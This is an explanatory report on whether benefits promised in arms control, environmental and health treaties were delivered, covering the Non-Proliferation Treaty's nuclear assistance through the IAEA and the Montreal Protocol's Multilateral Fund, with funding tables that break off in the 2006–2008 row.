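# Were promised treaty benefits delivered? The record in arms control, environmental and health agreements

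## What is a treaty inducement, and when has it been delivered?

A treaty inducement is a benefit that states offer another state in return for joining an agreement or accepting its limits. It may be money, equipment, training, market access or a supply of medicine. The benefit clause is the treaty text or later decision that promises it. Such clauses are common in arms control, environmental and health agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and richer countries promised to pay the extra cost for developing countries that agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same practice at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which supports its members' peaceful chemistry as well as inspecting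 their plants. Published figures can be used to check whether such benefits arrived, though the bodies that publish them count different things.

Drafters of treaties on artificial intelligence ask about this record because they hope to use similar inducements. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety protocols, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive to take part. Governments will also know this history, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that they may trust conditions with a successful precedent and disfavour those that have failed.

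### Why states offer benefits

The simplest reason to offer an inducement is that a global limit can leave the world better off but some countries worse off, and those countries have little reason to sign unless others compensate them. *Financial Transfers*, a paper on climate bargaining, argues that the gains from an efficient emissions agreement are so uneven that, without transfers, many countries would stay out or the parties would settle for weaker cuts.

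Some states could bear the cost but see no need to. *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (Mitchell and Keilbach 2001) examines problems in which harm runs one way, such as from an upstream polluter to a downstream town. The victims must then change the behavior of a state that does not suffer the harm itself. Mitchell and Keilbach argue that strong victims tend to threaten sanctions, while weak ones tend to offer rewards.

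Strength in this sense depends on the target. The market for refrigerants shrank for countries outside the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, and Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says this pressure all but forced latecomers to join. Mitchell and Keilbach, however, cite the judgement that trade restrictions would not have held back China and India, because their potential home markets were so large. Both accounts may be right, since a small importer needs foreign suppliers, while a country of a billion people can produce its own refrigerants. India was planning to expand its production when it first resisted joining. Rewards can also become threats, because once a fund is making payments, its donors can threaten to withhold them.

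In other agreements the payer is buying something it wants, so it has a self-interested reason to keep paying. Vaccine manufacturers need the influenza viruses that countries share through the World Health Organization (WHO), and the United States wanted Soviet warheads under guard.

The form of the benefit affects how easily anyone can check that it came. Cash leaves a bank record, but "cash" covers both grants and loans. Climate Funds Update's *Notes and Methodology*, the guide to a database of the large multilateral climate funds, explains that the database counts gross flows, so a loan counts the same as a grant of equal size. Technical assistance means advice, studies, and help in preparing projects and transferring technology, normally free of charge. Technology itself (equipment, designs, licences) is harder to value because the supplier often sets the price. Market access costs the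 donor's treasury little and depends on continued approval from export officials. Access to products, such as vaccines in a pandemic, may go untested until an emergency.

### From promise to result

A treaty benefit passes through six stages, from promise to result. The parties first promise the benefit in the treaty. Individual donors then make pledges, which are stated intentions to contribute a sum and may or may not be legally binding. Next, the donors pay, and a board approves projects. The fund then disburses the money, meaning that it sends it to a project or recipient. If all goes well, this produces a result, such as a converted factory, a dismantled missile or a working laboratory.

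A promise can fail before anyone pledges if its wording doesn't oblige anyone in particular to deliver it. In 2009 developed countries set a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 without dividing it among themselves. Climate Funds Update (2026) points out that neither that goal nor its 2024 successor specified how much should come from public budgets and how much from private investors. Devex's *Climate funding*, written when the data ended in 2018, quotes an interviewee who found no conclusive evidence of success but thought the agreement was "fuzzy enough" that failure was also hard to show.

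The shortfall between pledges and payments is easier to count. Welch and Laub, in *Multilateral Funding Tracker*, report that about 8.5% of all pledges to the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, have not become contributions, which they attribute to late payment, economic trouble and political change. The gap is wider at the Green Climate Fund, the largest of the funds that serve the UN climate agreements. Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz (2026), in *Climate Finance Thematic Briefing*, put its pledges up to 2025 at $29.96 billion and its deposits at $23.78 billion, or 79% of the amount pledged. The much smaller Least Developed Countries Fund had received 95%. Part of the Green Climate Fund's gap exists because its current round runs to 2027, but some of it may never close because the United States stopped all its climate finance in 2025, according to Climate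 Funds Update.

Instead of cash, some donors provide promissory notes, which are written promises to pay later. Of the $16.48 billion that the World Bank held in trust for the Green Climate Fund on 30 September 2025, $4.74 billion was in such notes.

Money can then remain unspent. The Green Climate Fund planned to approve $2.5 billion of projects in 2016 but had approved about a tenth of that by the middle of the year, according to Devex's *The world's largest international climate funds* (2016). It had approved 17 projects since its foundation and disbursed nothing. Nine years later the backlog had moved from approval to transfer, and the World Bank listed $13.54 billion that the board had approved but the trustee had not yet transferred. Long projects draw their money in stages, so some backlog is normal. Climate Funds Update also warns that a low disbursement figure can result from slow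 donors, slow recipients or a fund that does not report what happened after approval.

The last link is the hardest to measure. Climate Funds Update's "disbursed" column includes administrative spending, which may be necessary but reaches no recipient. Money that does reach a recipient can still change little. France's neighbours agreed to help pay for reducing the salt that French mines put into the Rhine, but the political scientist Thomas Bernauer, cited by Mitchell and Keilbach, concluded that the agreement had only a small effect on French behaviour.

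### Who owes what

An assessed contribution is a payer's share of an agreed budget, set by a formula. The formula is often the UN scale of assessments, which sets each member's share of the UN regular budget based mainly on national income. For a voluntary contribution, each payer chooses the amount, even where a target or suggested share exists. Some bodies use both. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses its members for the regular budget, which pays for inspections, and asks them for voluntary contributions to its technical cooperation fund.

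Arrears are contributions that are due and unpaid. The term suits assessed contributions better than voluntary ones, because a state that pledges nothing to a voluntary fund is never in arrears, however little it gives.

Many funds refill through replenishment, a periodic negotiation that sets the budget for the next few years. For the Green Climate Fund's 2024–2027 round, donors pledged $9.322 billion at a conference in Bonn in October 2023. Ten more countries pledged afterwards, bringing the total to $12.8 billion from 34 contributors, according to UNFCCC (2024), a report by the UN climate convention's secretariat. The Bonn figure included credit for donors who pay early, so not all of it was future payments. Replenishment totals may also contain carry-over, which is money due or left from an earlier period that counts in the next period's budget. Adding up successive budgets without subtracting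 carry-over counts the same money twice.

Additionality, the requirement that promised money be new and not relabelled from existing aid, is easier to write down than to enforce. According to an interviewee in Devex, Australia called its climate money "new and additional" because it came from a new year's budget. Mobilised private finance, meaning private investment that accountants credit to a public intervention, raises a similar doubt because nobody can observe what the investor would have done without that intervention. Donors may also earmark money, restricting it to a project, region or country. Earmarked money counts in full towards a pledge, even if the recipient would have spent it on something else. Welch and Laub find that the United States and Denmark typically earmark about half of their multilateral funding, while France and Belgium earmark very little.

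### The delivery ratio and what it leaves out

The simplest measure of performance is the delivery ratio:

delivery ratio = amount delivered ÷ amount promised

How much of a promised benefit has been "delivered" depends on which stage of funding is counted. Suppose the parties to a treaty promise $400 million over four years through a fund. By the end of the fourth year, donors have paid in $380 million, the fund's board has approved $300 million of projects, and the fund has paid out $200 million.

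| Link measured | Amount | Share of the $400 million promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in by donors | $380 million | 95% |
| Approved for projects | $300 million | 75% |
| Disbursed | $200 million | 50% |

A donor government that announces 95% and a recipient that complains of 50% can both be right. The fund's managers can cite another figure, the "disbursement ratio", which divides disbursements by approved funding and is 67% in the example. Climate Investment Funds (2025), a group of funds that work through development banks, publishes this ratio. It is a useful guide to how fast approved projects draw money, but it does not depend on how much the parties promised.

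The ratio also needs a date, because whether a promise counts as delivered can depend on the year. According to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, developed countries missed the $100 billion goal in 2020 but passed it in 2022.

A more serious weakness is that a modest promise is easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties in general in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They largely accepted other scholars' observation that states mostly comply with their agreements, with little enforcement. But they did not find it reassuring, because compliance is often high when governments write treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Donors can likewise promise little more money than they would have given anyway. For example, fully meeting the target in the 2024 climate decision would show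 fairly little. The decision called for efforts to triple the yearly outflows of five funds from their 2022 level by 2030. Climate Funds Update puts that level at about $1.9 billion and considers the $5.7 billion target unambitious, because outflows in 2022 were lower than in any of the three years before.

So the ratio has to stand beside an estimate of need. The two combine by multiplication:

delivered ÷ need = (delivered ÷ promised) × (promised ÷ need)

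If the invented treaty's recipients need $2 billion, the promise covers 20% of that need, the donors' payments cover 19%, and the disbursements cover 10%, or $200 million. If another treaty with the same need promised $1.6 billion and disbursed only 40% of it, or $640 million, its delivery ratio would be worse, but its recipients would receive more than three times as much. Estimates of need are also somewhat suspect, since recipients gain from high estimates and donors from low ones.

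### The choice of cases

The evidence comes from five cases, which differ in features a drafter can control: how exact the wording is, whether a dedicated institution handles the benefit, and whether a formula sets the contributions.

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers the longest record and a loosely worded promise, which the IAEA carries out in large part through its voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund; the fund's yardstick is the rate of attainment, or payments divided by that year's target.
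- The Montreal Protocol has its own fund and assessed contributions, and it pays Article 5 parties (developing countries eligible for later deadlines and funding) the agreed incremental cost, which is the extra cost of compliance that the fund's governing body accepts.
- The $100 billion climate goal is the largest promise of the five, and the donors never divided it into national shares.
- American threat reduction, which began in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, shows what happens when a single donor wants the result for its own safety and its legislature votes the money each year.
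- The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011, brings in companies, which pay towards a virus-sharing system that they themselves use.

Five cases cannot prove a cause, partly because three yes-or-no features make eight possible combinations, which leaves at least three without a case. The five also differ in scale, in the number of payers and in what the payers get back. All five are well documented, and promises that nobody tracked may have fared worse. The selection problem that Downs and colleagues describe also applies here with some force, because governments that already intend to pay may be more willing to accept an exact formula. The formula would then accompany reliable payment without producing it. The cases can still disprove a claim that is too strong. For example, one vague promise that was delivered in full would show that precise wording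 is not indispensable.

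## Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty deliver peaceful nuclear assistance?

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. It also commits those able to help to do so, especially in countries without nuclear weapons and with regard for the needs of developing areas. The article does not specify a sum, a date, the equipment to be supplied or who should deliver the assistance. The IAEA, which already ran an assistance programme when the treaty opened for signature in 1968, took on much of the work.

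The IAEA's technical cooperation programme serves the agency's members, whether or not they have joined the treaty. According to the *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), Pakistan, which never joined, received €1.27 million for national projects that year, more than Egypt (€0.70 million) or Indonesia (€0.67 million), which both renounced nuclear weapons. The assistance is a weaker inducement to join because states can receive it without accepting the treaty's limits. The agency's accounts are also an imperfect measure of assistance under Article IV, since they include help to states outside the treaty and omit what governments give each other directly.

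### How a request becomes a project

The programme runs in two-year cycles, and recipient governments initiate the projects. Under IAEA guidelines for the 2026–2027 cycle, governments had until 31 May 2024 to propose projects and until 31 August to submit draft designs with a work plan. Agency staff were then to comment on the drafts twice before the final designs were due in May 2025. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors and a committee of member states were to consider the programme that November, for a start in January 2026. A health ministry that noticed a need in June 2024 would ordinarily have to wait for the cycle that begins in 2028.

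The IAEA's *TC Programme Quality Criteria* (2020) requires a technical cooperation project to address "an area of real need" in which the country already has a national programme with strong government support. The project must also either bring a social or economic benefit where nuclear technology has an advantage over the alternatives, or lay groundwork such as safety rules or energy planning. The Department of Safeguards, which runs the agency's inspections, also checks projects for proliferation risk, according to the IAEA's *The TC programme cycle*. A country that wants a radiation source must first meet the main international requirements for radiation safety.

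Past budgets largely determine how much a country can ask for, although the agency describes the programme as demand-driven. The guidelines advise governments to plan around what they received from the fund in the previous cycle, and an IAEA note of February 2026 repeats the advice for 2028–2029. A government that follows this advice will leave out requests that don't fit within that amount, so they never appear in the statistics.

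Recipients also pay a charge, called national participation costs, equal to 5% of the core funding of new national projects. At least half is due before work starts, and least developed countries are exempt. The agency invoiced €4.29 million for 2024 and was still owed €0.72 million at the end of the year, including debts from earlier years. Governments must also clear the equipment through customs, move it from the port, insure it and maintain it. Under the guidelines, the recipient or an outside donor is expected to add money for large purchases.

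### A voluntary fund with a formula

Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. The Board recommends a yearly target and the General Conference, in which every member has a vote, adopts it. In the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024), the Conference set the target at €98 million and "urges" all members to contribute. Each member's suggested share comes from a simple formula:

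suggested share = the member's base rate × the target

The base rates follow the UN scale of assessments, except that the United States has a rate of 25% instead of its 22% for the UN regular budget. The other large payers' rates are therefore slightly lower than their UN rates. Canada's rate for 2024 was 2.528%, so its share of the €96 million target was €2,426,880.

Some governments treat their voluntary share as an obligation. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026*, a public spending record, describes a payment of C$3.93 million as a "voluntary assessed contribution" and lists the expected result as Canada meeting its financial obligations to the agency.

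The agency's series for 2015 to 2024 shows how well this arrangement has worked.

| Year | Target (€ million) | Pledged (€ million) | Paid (€ million) | Rate of attainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 94.1% |
| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 93.5% |
| 2017 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 98.7% |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 92.6% |
| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 92.4% |
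| 2021 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 95.5% |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 97.7% |
| 2023 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 97.5% |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 95.0% |

Over the ten years, members paid €828 million, or 95% of the targets' total of €869 million. They paid more than 99% of what they had pledged, a better record than the Global Fund's, so nearly all of the shortfall came from governments that pledged too little or nothing. The pledges may look dependable because many governments make them late, perhaps once they have the money. Only 33 members had pledged for 2025 by 13 September 2024, according to the IAEA's *Report on Contributions Pledged to the Technical Cooperation Fund for 2025* (2024).

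The rate of attainment for 2025 was higher than in any of those ten years. In a June 2026 statement to the Board, the G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, put it at 99.6%, which implies payments of about €97.6 million. The bloc was still unhappy because the programme's total new resources had fallen, as had new money from outside the fund.

The members who pay also help set the target every few years, at a level acceptable to them. Attainment therefore measures whether they keep their promise, but not whether the amount promised satisfies Article IV. Between 2016 and 2024 the target rose by 14% while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter, so the amount promised fell by roughly a tenth in real terms.

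### Why fifty missing payers hardly matter

Of the agency's 177 members in 2024, 111 paid at least their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. Attainment still reached 95% because the shares are so unequal. The United States, China, Japan and Germany together account for 53% of the target, while the 50 members that paid nothing account for 3.8%. More than half of that 3.8% was Spain's share of €1.97 million. Spain pledged €470,000 but had paid nothing by the end of the year. If it had paid its full share, attainment would have been 97%. The other 49 members owed €1.7 million between them, and the Gambia, Samoa and Tonga each had a share of €960.

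Counting countries therefore makes the fund look worse than it is, but the attainment rate doesn't show how much the fund depends on a few of them. Without the American payment of €23.7 million, the 2024 attainment rate would have been 70%.

Several of the 50 took part in the programme in other ways. Chile paid none of its €387,840 share, but it paid €90,568 in participation costs and received €1.06 million for national projects. Tanzania left its €9,600 share unpaid but put €453,367 into its own projects. Governments seem more willing to pay when a particular project at home depends on it. Some members with small shares gave far more than the formula suggested. Cameroon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each paid more than five times their share.

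### Money that donors direct

Donors also make extrabudgetary contributions on top of their shares of the fund, usually for purposes they choose. These grew from €11.9 million in 2015, or 15% of the programme's new resources, to €34.1 million in 2024, or 25%. The United States gave €15.4 million of the 2024 total and Japan €9.3 million, together nearly three quarters. Saudi Arabia followed with €2.3 million. About €1.9 million came from governments paying for projects in their own countries.

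The best-known channel for such money is the Peaceful Uses Initiative. The United States launched it at the treaty's 2010 review conference, promised $50 million over five years and invited other states to contribute another $50 million. Contributions to the initiative also pay for agency work outside the technical cooperation programme, so adding them to the extrabudgetary figures would count some money twice.

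The Board approves more projects than the fund can pay for, and the unfunded ones wait until a donor agrees to pay for them. Recipients have requested these projects and agency staff have checked them, but donors decide whether they go ahead. A donor can also restrict its money to a region or subject, and can later move it elsewhere. In 2024 the agency transferred €0.36 million out of the programme on donors' instructions.

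The agency also does not always spend the money quickly. It began 2024 with €59.9 million in uncommitted extrabudgetary money, €38.4 million of it from the United States. It spent €28.9 million from extrabudgetary sources during the year. Part of this delay is harmless, because donors pay in advance for equipment that takes years to order and install.

The G-77 and China welcome extrabudgetary contributions but argue that they cannot be a reliable source of funding and should not replace the fund. These contributions did fall sharply, from €44.1 million in 2020 to €23.5 million in 2021, while payments to the fund rose by about €4 million. A drop that large in one year makes it hard for a ministry to plan a four-year project.

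### What the recipients received

In June 2025, the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* reported that the programme had supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, including 36 least developed countries. It funded 1,783 fellowships and scientific visits and trained more than 3,700 people in courses. It spent €137 million, including regional projects and common costs, or about €0.9 million per country or territory. Just over half went on equipment and other purchases, and the rest on experts, training and meetings.

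Health and nutrition received 30% of the spending, food and agriculture 21%, and energy 5% (€7.3 million). Much of the food and agriculture work uses radiation or isotopes, for example to sterilise insect pests or to trace fertiliser through soil.

Malawi's radiotherapy project shows how the agency can respond to a request for help. In 2022 the agency launched Rays of Hope, an initiative to widen access to cancer treatment, and by mid-2025 more than 90 members, including Malawi, had asked for help through it. As a least developed country, Malawi owed no participation costs, but the agency expects extra funding for large purchases such as a linear accelerator, the machine that produces the treatment beam. Malawi's account for its own projects held €3.4 million at the start of 2024. That year the agency spent €5.3 million on national projects in Malawi, more than in any other country, including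 €4.2 million on purchases. The accelerator was probably the largest item.

Only €0.3 million of Malawi's total came from the Technical Cooperation Fund. The rest was extrabudgetary, a category that includes a government's own deposits as well as donations. In June 2025 Grossi listed Malawi, Kenya and Niger as countries to which the agency had provided accelerators. Using the machines to treat patients is largely Malawi's responsibility, and requires trained staff, steady electricity and a maintenance budget. Grossi counted machines and trainees in his statement, but those figures don't show how many patients completed treatment.

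Donors have complaints about the programme too. In *Agenda item 3* (2026), Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna wanted resources to go primarily to the countries with the greatest development needs. In 2024 the agency spent €2.1 million on national projects in Argentina and €0.6 million in China, which was also the second-largest contributor to the fund. At the same meeting, the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Ageny (IAEA)* (2026) encouraged the agency to prioritise further among its projects and be more transparent, to avoid duplication. Article IV only partly supports Australia's position, since it calls for consideration of developing areas but extends the exchange of technology to every party.

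### Assistance or access?

The record is good when measured by whether the agency's programme received and spent its money. But many developing countries think the treaty promised more. They read it as giving states that gave up nuclear weapons a claim to nuclear technology itself, including reactors and the means to make fuel. On this reading, a supplier that refuses to sell breaks the bargain, no matter how many fellowships it funds.

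The G-77 and China made much of this case in a June 2026 statement. The bloc considers the transfer of nuclear technology and equipment the agency's main statutory function. It objects to delays and denials of equipment and to visa restrictions, which it says some member states impose arbitrarily, and it rejects any conditions on assistance, including those about nuclear security. It also compares the fund with the money available for the agency's other work. The IAEA recorded €423 million in revenue from assessed contributions in 2024, more than four times the fund's target. That budget pays for inspections but also for nuclear science and the staff who run technical cooperation, so comparing the two figures overstates the imbalance.

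Supplier governments stress the treaty's conditions. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy "in conformity with" the duties not to spread or acquire weapons, and Article III forbids exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards (inspections and accounting) apply to the material. Suppliers therefore read the "fullest possible" exchange as the fullest compatible with preventing proliferation, and hold that no supplier owes a particular customer a particular plant. The dispute is sharpest over enrichment, because the same centrifuges can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Suppliers also argue that controls increase trade in less sensitive goods, since governments would license fewer sales if they could not trust the buyer.

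Their caution dates back to at least 1974, when India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common export rules and in 2011 tightened those on enrichment and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel). In a more recent case, Grossi reported in June 2025 that the agency had concluded that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, and that Iran had since accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

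Critics reply that most parties to the treaty had no part in writing the group's rules. They also point to its 2008 decision to exempt India from the requirement that a buyer place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons, could then buy reactors and uranium abroad. This is hard for the suppliers to answer, because the exemption gave a state outside the treaty the access that was supposed to be a reward for joining. However, Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa all belong to the suppliers' group, so the division is not simply between rich and poor.

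It is difficult to say how much peaceful technology export controls have withheld. A fair test would need the number of refusals, the items concerned and the reasons, but suppliers exchange that information confidentially. Thirty-one countries operate power reactors, far fewer than have joined the treaty, but cost and small electricity grids would rule out reactors for many of the others even without export controls. A developing country that accepts safeguards and finds a willing seller can obtain the technology. Egypt, for example, is building four reactors at El Dabaa, with a Russian state company as contractor and a Russian loan of up to $25 billion.

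The technical cooperation figures cannot show whether the treaty delivered the promised assistance, because so little of the programme concerns the technology in dispute. Paying the fund in full would fulfil the narrower promise of projects and training but would not resolve the complaint about access to that technology. Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty's text also requires such access, and review conferences have repeatedly returned to the question.

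### The benefit that never came

Nobody disputes that the promise in Article V went unfulfilled. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours and to release natural gas from rock. States that gave up nuclear weapons could not develop such explosives themselves, so Article V promised them the potential benefits without discrimination. The charge for the explosive devices was to be as low as possible and to exclude the cost of research and development. These terms were more exact about price than anything in Article IV.

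No non-nuclear-weapon state ever received such an explosion under the article. The United States carried out 27 tests in its own programme between 1961 and 1973 and ended it in 1977. Radioactivity was a persistent problem, and in one experiment it contaminated the gas that the explosion was meant to release. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 explosions on its territory up to 1988, some of them to create underground storage or put out fires at gas wells. India's description of its 1974 test as peaceful exposed another problem, which was that a device built for excavation could also be used as a weapon.

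The delivery ratio for Article V is zero, but this failure differed from an unpaid pledge because peaceful nuclear explosions proved dirtier and less useful than their promoters had expected. The intended recipients probably lost little by going without, and the pricing rule could not help because the explosions were not worth buying. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, prohibits all nuclear explosions, and in 2000 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed to interpret Article V in the light of that ban.

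## How does the Montreal Protocol's fund raise and spend its money?

The Montreal Protocol's promise is narrower than Article IV's, covering only the agreed incremental costs of developing countries (Article 5 parties). The parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay these costs. By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, 86% of which were complete, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

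The fund's first projects helped factories and repair workshops give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Many users switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, but the parties are now phasing those out too. Others moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added limits on HFCs, so some countries now need money to replace the chemicals they adopted in place of CFCs.

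### How experts estimate the need

Each three-year funding cycle begins when the parties ask the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of volunteer experts from donor and recipient countries, to estimate how much money recipients will need to meet the treaty limits that fall due. The parties also tell the panel what method to use. For 2027–2029, they asked for an estimate based on compliance with those limits and independent of the fund's own business plan.

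The core of the calculation is a quantity multiplied by a price:

cost of a cut = kilograms of chemical to eliminate × dollars per kilogram

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) took quantities from the data that governments report under the treaty, and prices from past projects or the fund's guidelines. It deducted 15% from manufacturing costs, because the fund does not pay for the foreign-owned part of a factory, and added an average of 9.6% for the agencies that run the projects. In May 2026 this gave the following range for the funding requirement.

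| Need for 2027–2029 ($ million) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFC use | 451 | 573 |
| Reducing HFC use | 702 | 1,053 |
| National ozone offices and the fund's running costs | 129 | 129 |
| Total | 1,282 | 1,755 |

More than half of the $473 million difference between the two estimates comes from timing. The high estimate includes more of the HFC work before 2030, while the low one defers about $270 million of it to later years, so a donor who prefers the low figure is partly choosing to pay later. Most of the remaining difference comes from HCFC prices. Past projects cost less per kilogram than the guidelines allow, and using their prices lowers the estimate by $122 million.

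The panel assumed that all 19 Article 5 parties that had not ratified the Kigali Amendment would do so by 2029, which raises the estimate, but left out the cost of project management units, which lowers it. The parties asked for new calculations in July 2026, and allAfrica reported a revised range of $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, about 4% lower at each end.

### One donor's share

The annual meeting of the parties then sets a budget for the three years and divides the new contributions among the donors. For 2024–2026 it adopted a budget of $965 million, including $525.6 million in new contributions ($175.2 million a year). *Decision XXXV/1*, published by the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, lists what each of 49 donors owes.

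The shares follow the UN scale of assessments, with a limit of 22% for any one donor. Only the United States reaches the limit. The other 48 donors have UN shares that add up to 46.037%, and the formula enlarges these in proportion until they cover the remaining 78% of the bill:

donor's share = UN share × 78 ÷ 46.037

Germany's UN share was 6.111%, so its share of the fund was 6.111 × 78 ÷ 46.037, or 10.354%. That share of $175.2 million a year is $18.14 million, or $54.4 million over the three years.

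The limit substantially changes what donors owe. China and other large developing economies pay much of the UN budget but nothing to this fund, so each donor's share is larger here than at the UN unless the limit reduces it. Without the limit, the United States would have owed 32% of the total, or $56.7 million a year instead of $38.5 million, and Germany would have owed about $2.4 million a year less.

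The American contribution has barely changed in dollars for almost thirty years, while US consumer prices have roughly doubled. GAO's *International Environment* (1997), testimony by the US Congress's audit agency, put the expected payment at about $39 million a year for 1997–1999.

Donors whose inflation is low enough can also choose to pay in their own currency at a rate fixed in advance. Germany's $18.14 million contribution became €16.75 million at about $1.08 to the euro. The fund gains if the euro then rises and loses if it falls. At $1.05 to the euro, for example, Germany's payment would have been worth $17.6 million but would still have met its obligation in full.

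A donor does not have to pay its whole contribution in cash. A promissory note counts as a contribution immediately, so a donor may have no arrears while part of its money is still in its own treasury. The donor can also run a project in a recipient country through its own agency and deduct the cost, up to a fifth of its contribution. Germany has regularly made these bilateral contributions through its development agency, GIZ. The Executive Committee must approve such projects like any others, so a donor cannot simply relabel its existing aid. But the donor chooses where to offer help, and its own experts and contractors may get the work.

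### Equal seats and a double majority

The Executive Committee, which approves the spending, has 14 members, seven from Article 5 parties and seven from the other parties. The parties choose the members each year. The committee tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

When all 14 members vote, a proposal needs at least ten votes, including at least four from donors and four from recipients. Any four donors or any four recipients can therefore block a proposal, even if the other ten members support it.

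The same double majority applies when the full meeting of the parties decides on the fund's money, and it protects donors even more there. At least 144 of the 198 parties are recipients, so under a simple two-thirds rule they could set the budget and make the donors pay for it. The double majority prevents this and also stops donors from rewriting the rules on their own.

The parties have so far never held a vote. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a vote at that month's extraordinary meeting, on the membership of another committee, would have been the first in the treaty's history. The voting rule probably still affects the bargaining, since each side knows it cannot be outvoted.

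### Which costs count

The parties have agreed a list of costs the fund can cover, such as converting factories, paying for patents and designs, training staff, retiring equipment early and importing substitutes. The fund also pays for national ozone offices, which issue import licences and collect data, and for training refrigeration technicians.

A factory can claim only "incremental" costs, meaning the extra cost of converting to another chemical compared with carrying on as before. Suppose a locally owned foam factory uses 40 tonnes of HCFCs a year and its extra cost would be $500,000. If the guidelines allow up to $10 per kilogram, the factory can receive at most 40,000 × $10, or $400,000, and the owner has to pay the other $100,000. A new roof or a bigger production line would not count, because the treaty does not require either. Small firms can claim more per kilogram because they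 spread the cost of new equipment over less output.

Governments usually have help managing the larger projects, mostly from the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The committee meets twice a year and approves the agencies' proposals in batches. At a recent meeting it approved 43 UNIDO projects in 22 countries for $14 million, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. One will convert Morocco's fisheries cold chain, including the refrigeration on boats and the freezing plants.

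### Paying in instalments

Most countries now have agreements that cover several years and a whole sector, instead of separate grants for each factory. Each agreement sets the country's maximum consumption for each year and a timetable of payments. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can calculate it from factory and customs records without visiting every user.

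To receive the next instalment, a country normally has to show that it stayed within its limits, show that it spent a reasonable part of the previous payment, and submit a plan for the coming period. An independent auditor verifies the consumption figures, though the committee checks only a sample of small consumers each year. If a country exceeds its limit, the committee can cut its funding by a set amount for each excess kilogram.

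In 2013, for example, the fund's Executive Committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to close down its HCFC production by 2030. It allotted $95 million to the first stage, in four yearly instalments of about $24 million. In return, China had to freeze production in 2013 and cut it by 10% by 2015. The World Bank arranged yearly checks of the plants' records, and the committee considered the results before it released more money.

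The treaty then required developing countries to make cuts of 35% by 2020 and 67.5% by 2025, and it requires cuts of 97.5% by 2030. The panel's estimate includes $23.5 million for China's third stage in 2027–2029 and the same sum in 2030–2032. Part of the money would therefore come after the 2030 deadline, when the committee can see whether the plants have closed. The fund does something similar with servicing money for repair workshops, paying the last 10% in the plan's final year.

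Auditors check only the production and trade they know about. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that every country should have stopped making by 2010, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the fund had paid for the closure of CFC plants. The likely source was unregistered production that no auditor had visited. The fund also pays some plants to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making one of the HCFCs, but according to the Ozone Secretariat, measurements of the atmosphere still show more of the gas than governments' reports can explain. The instalments are therefore strong evidence that recipients met their reported targets, but somewhat weaker evidence about total emissions.

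### What donors have promised since 1991

The panel's record of the fund's budgets, with the latest decision added, shows how much of each one was new money.

| Period | New contributions ($ million) | Carry-over ($ million) | Interest ($ million) | Total budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1993 | 240.0 | – | – | 240.0 |
| 1994–1996 | 455.0 | 55.0 | – | 510.0 |
| 1997–1999 | 466.0 | 74.0 | – | 540.0 |
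| 2000–2002 | 440.0 | 35.7 | – | 475.7 |
| 2003–2005 | 474.0 | 76.0 | 23.0 | 573.0 |
| 2006–2008 | 400.4 | 59.6 | 10.0 | 470.0 |
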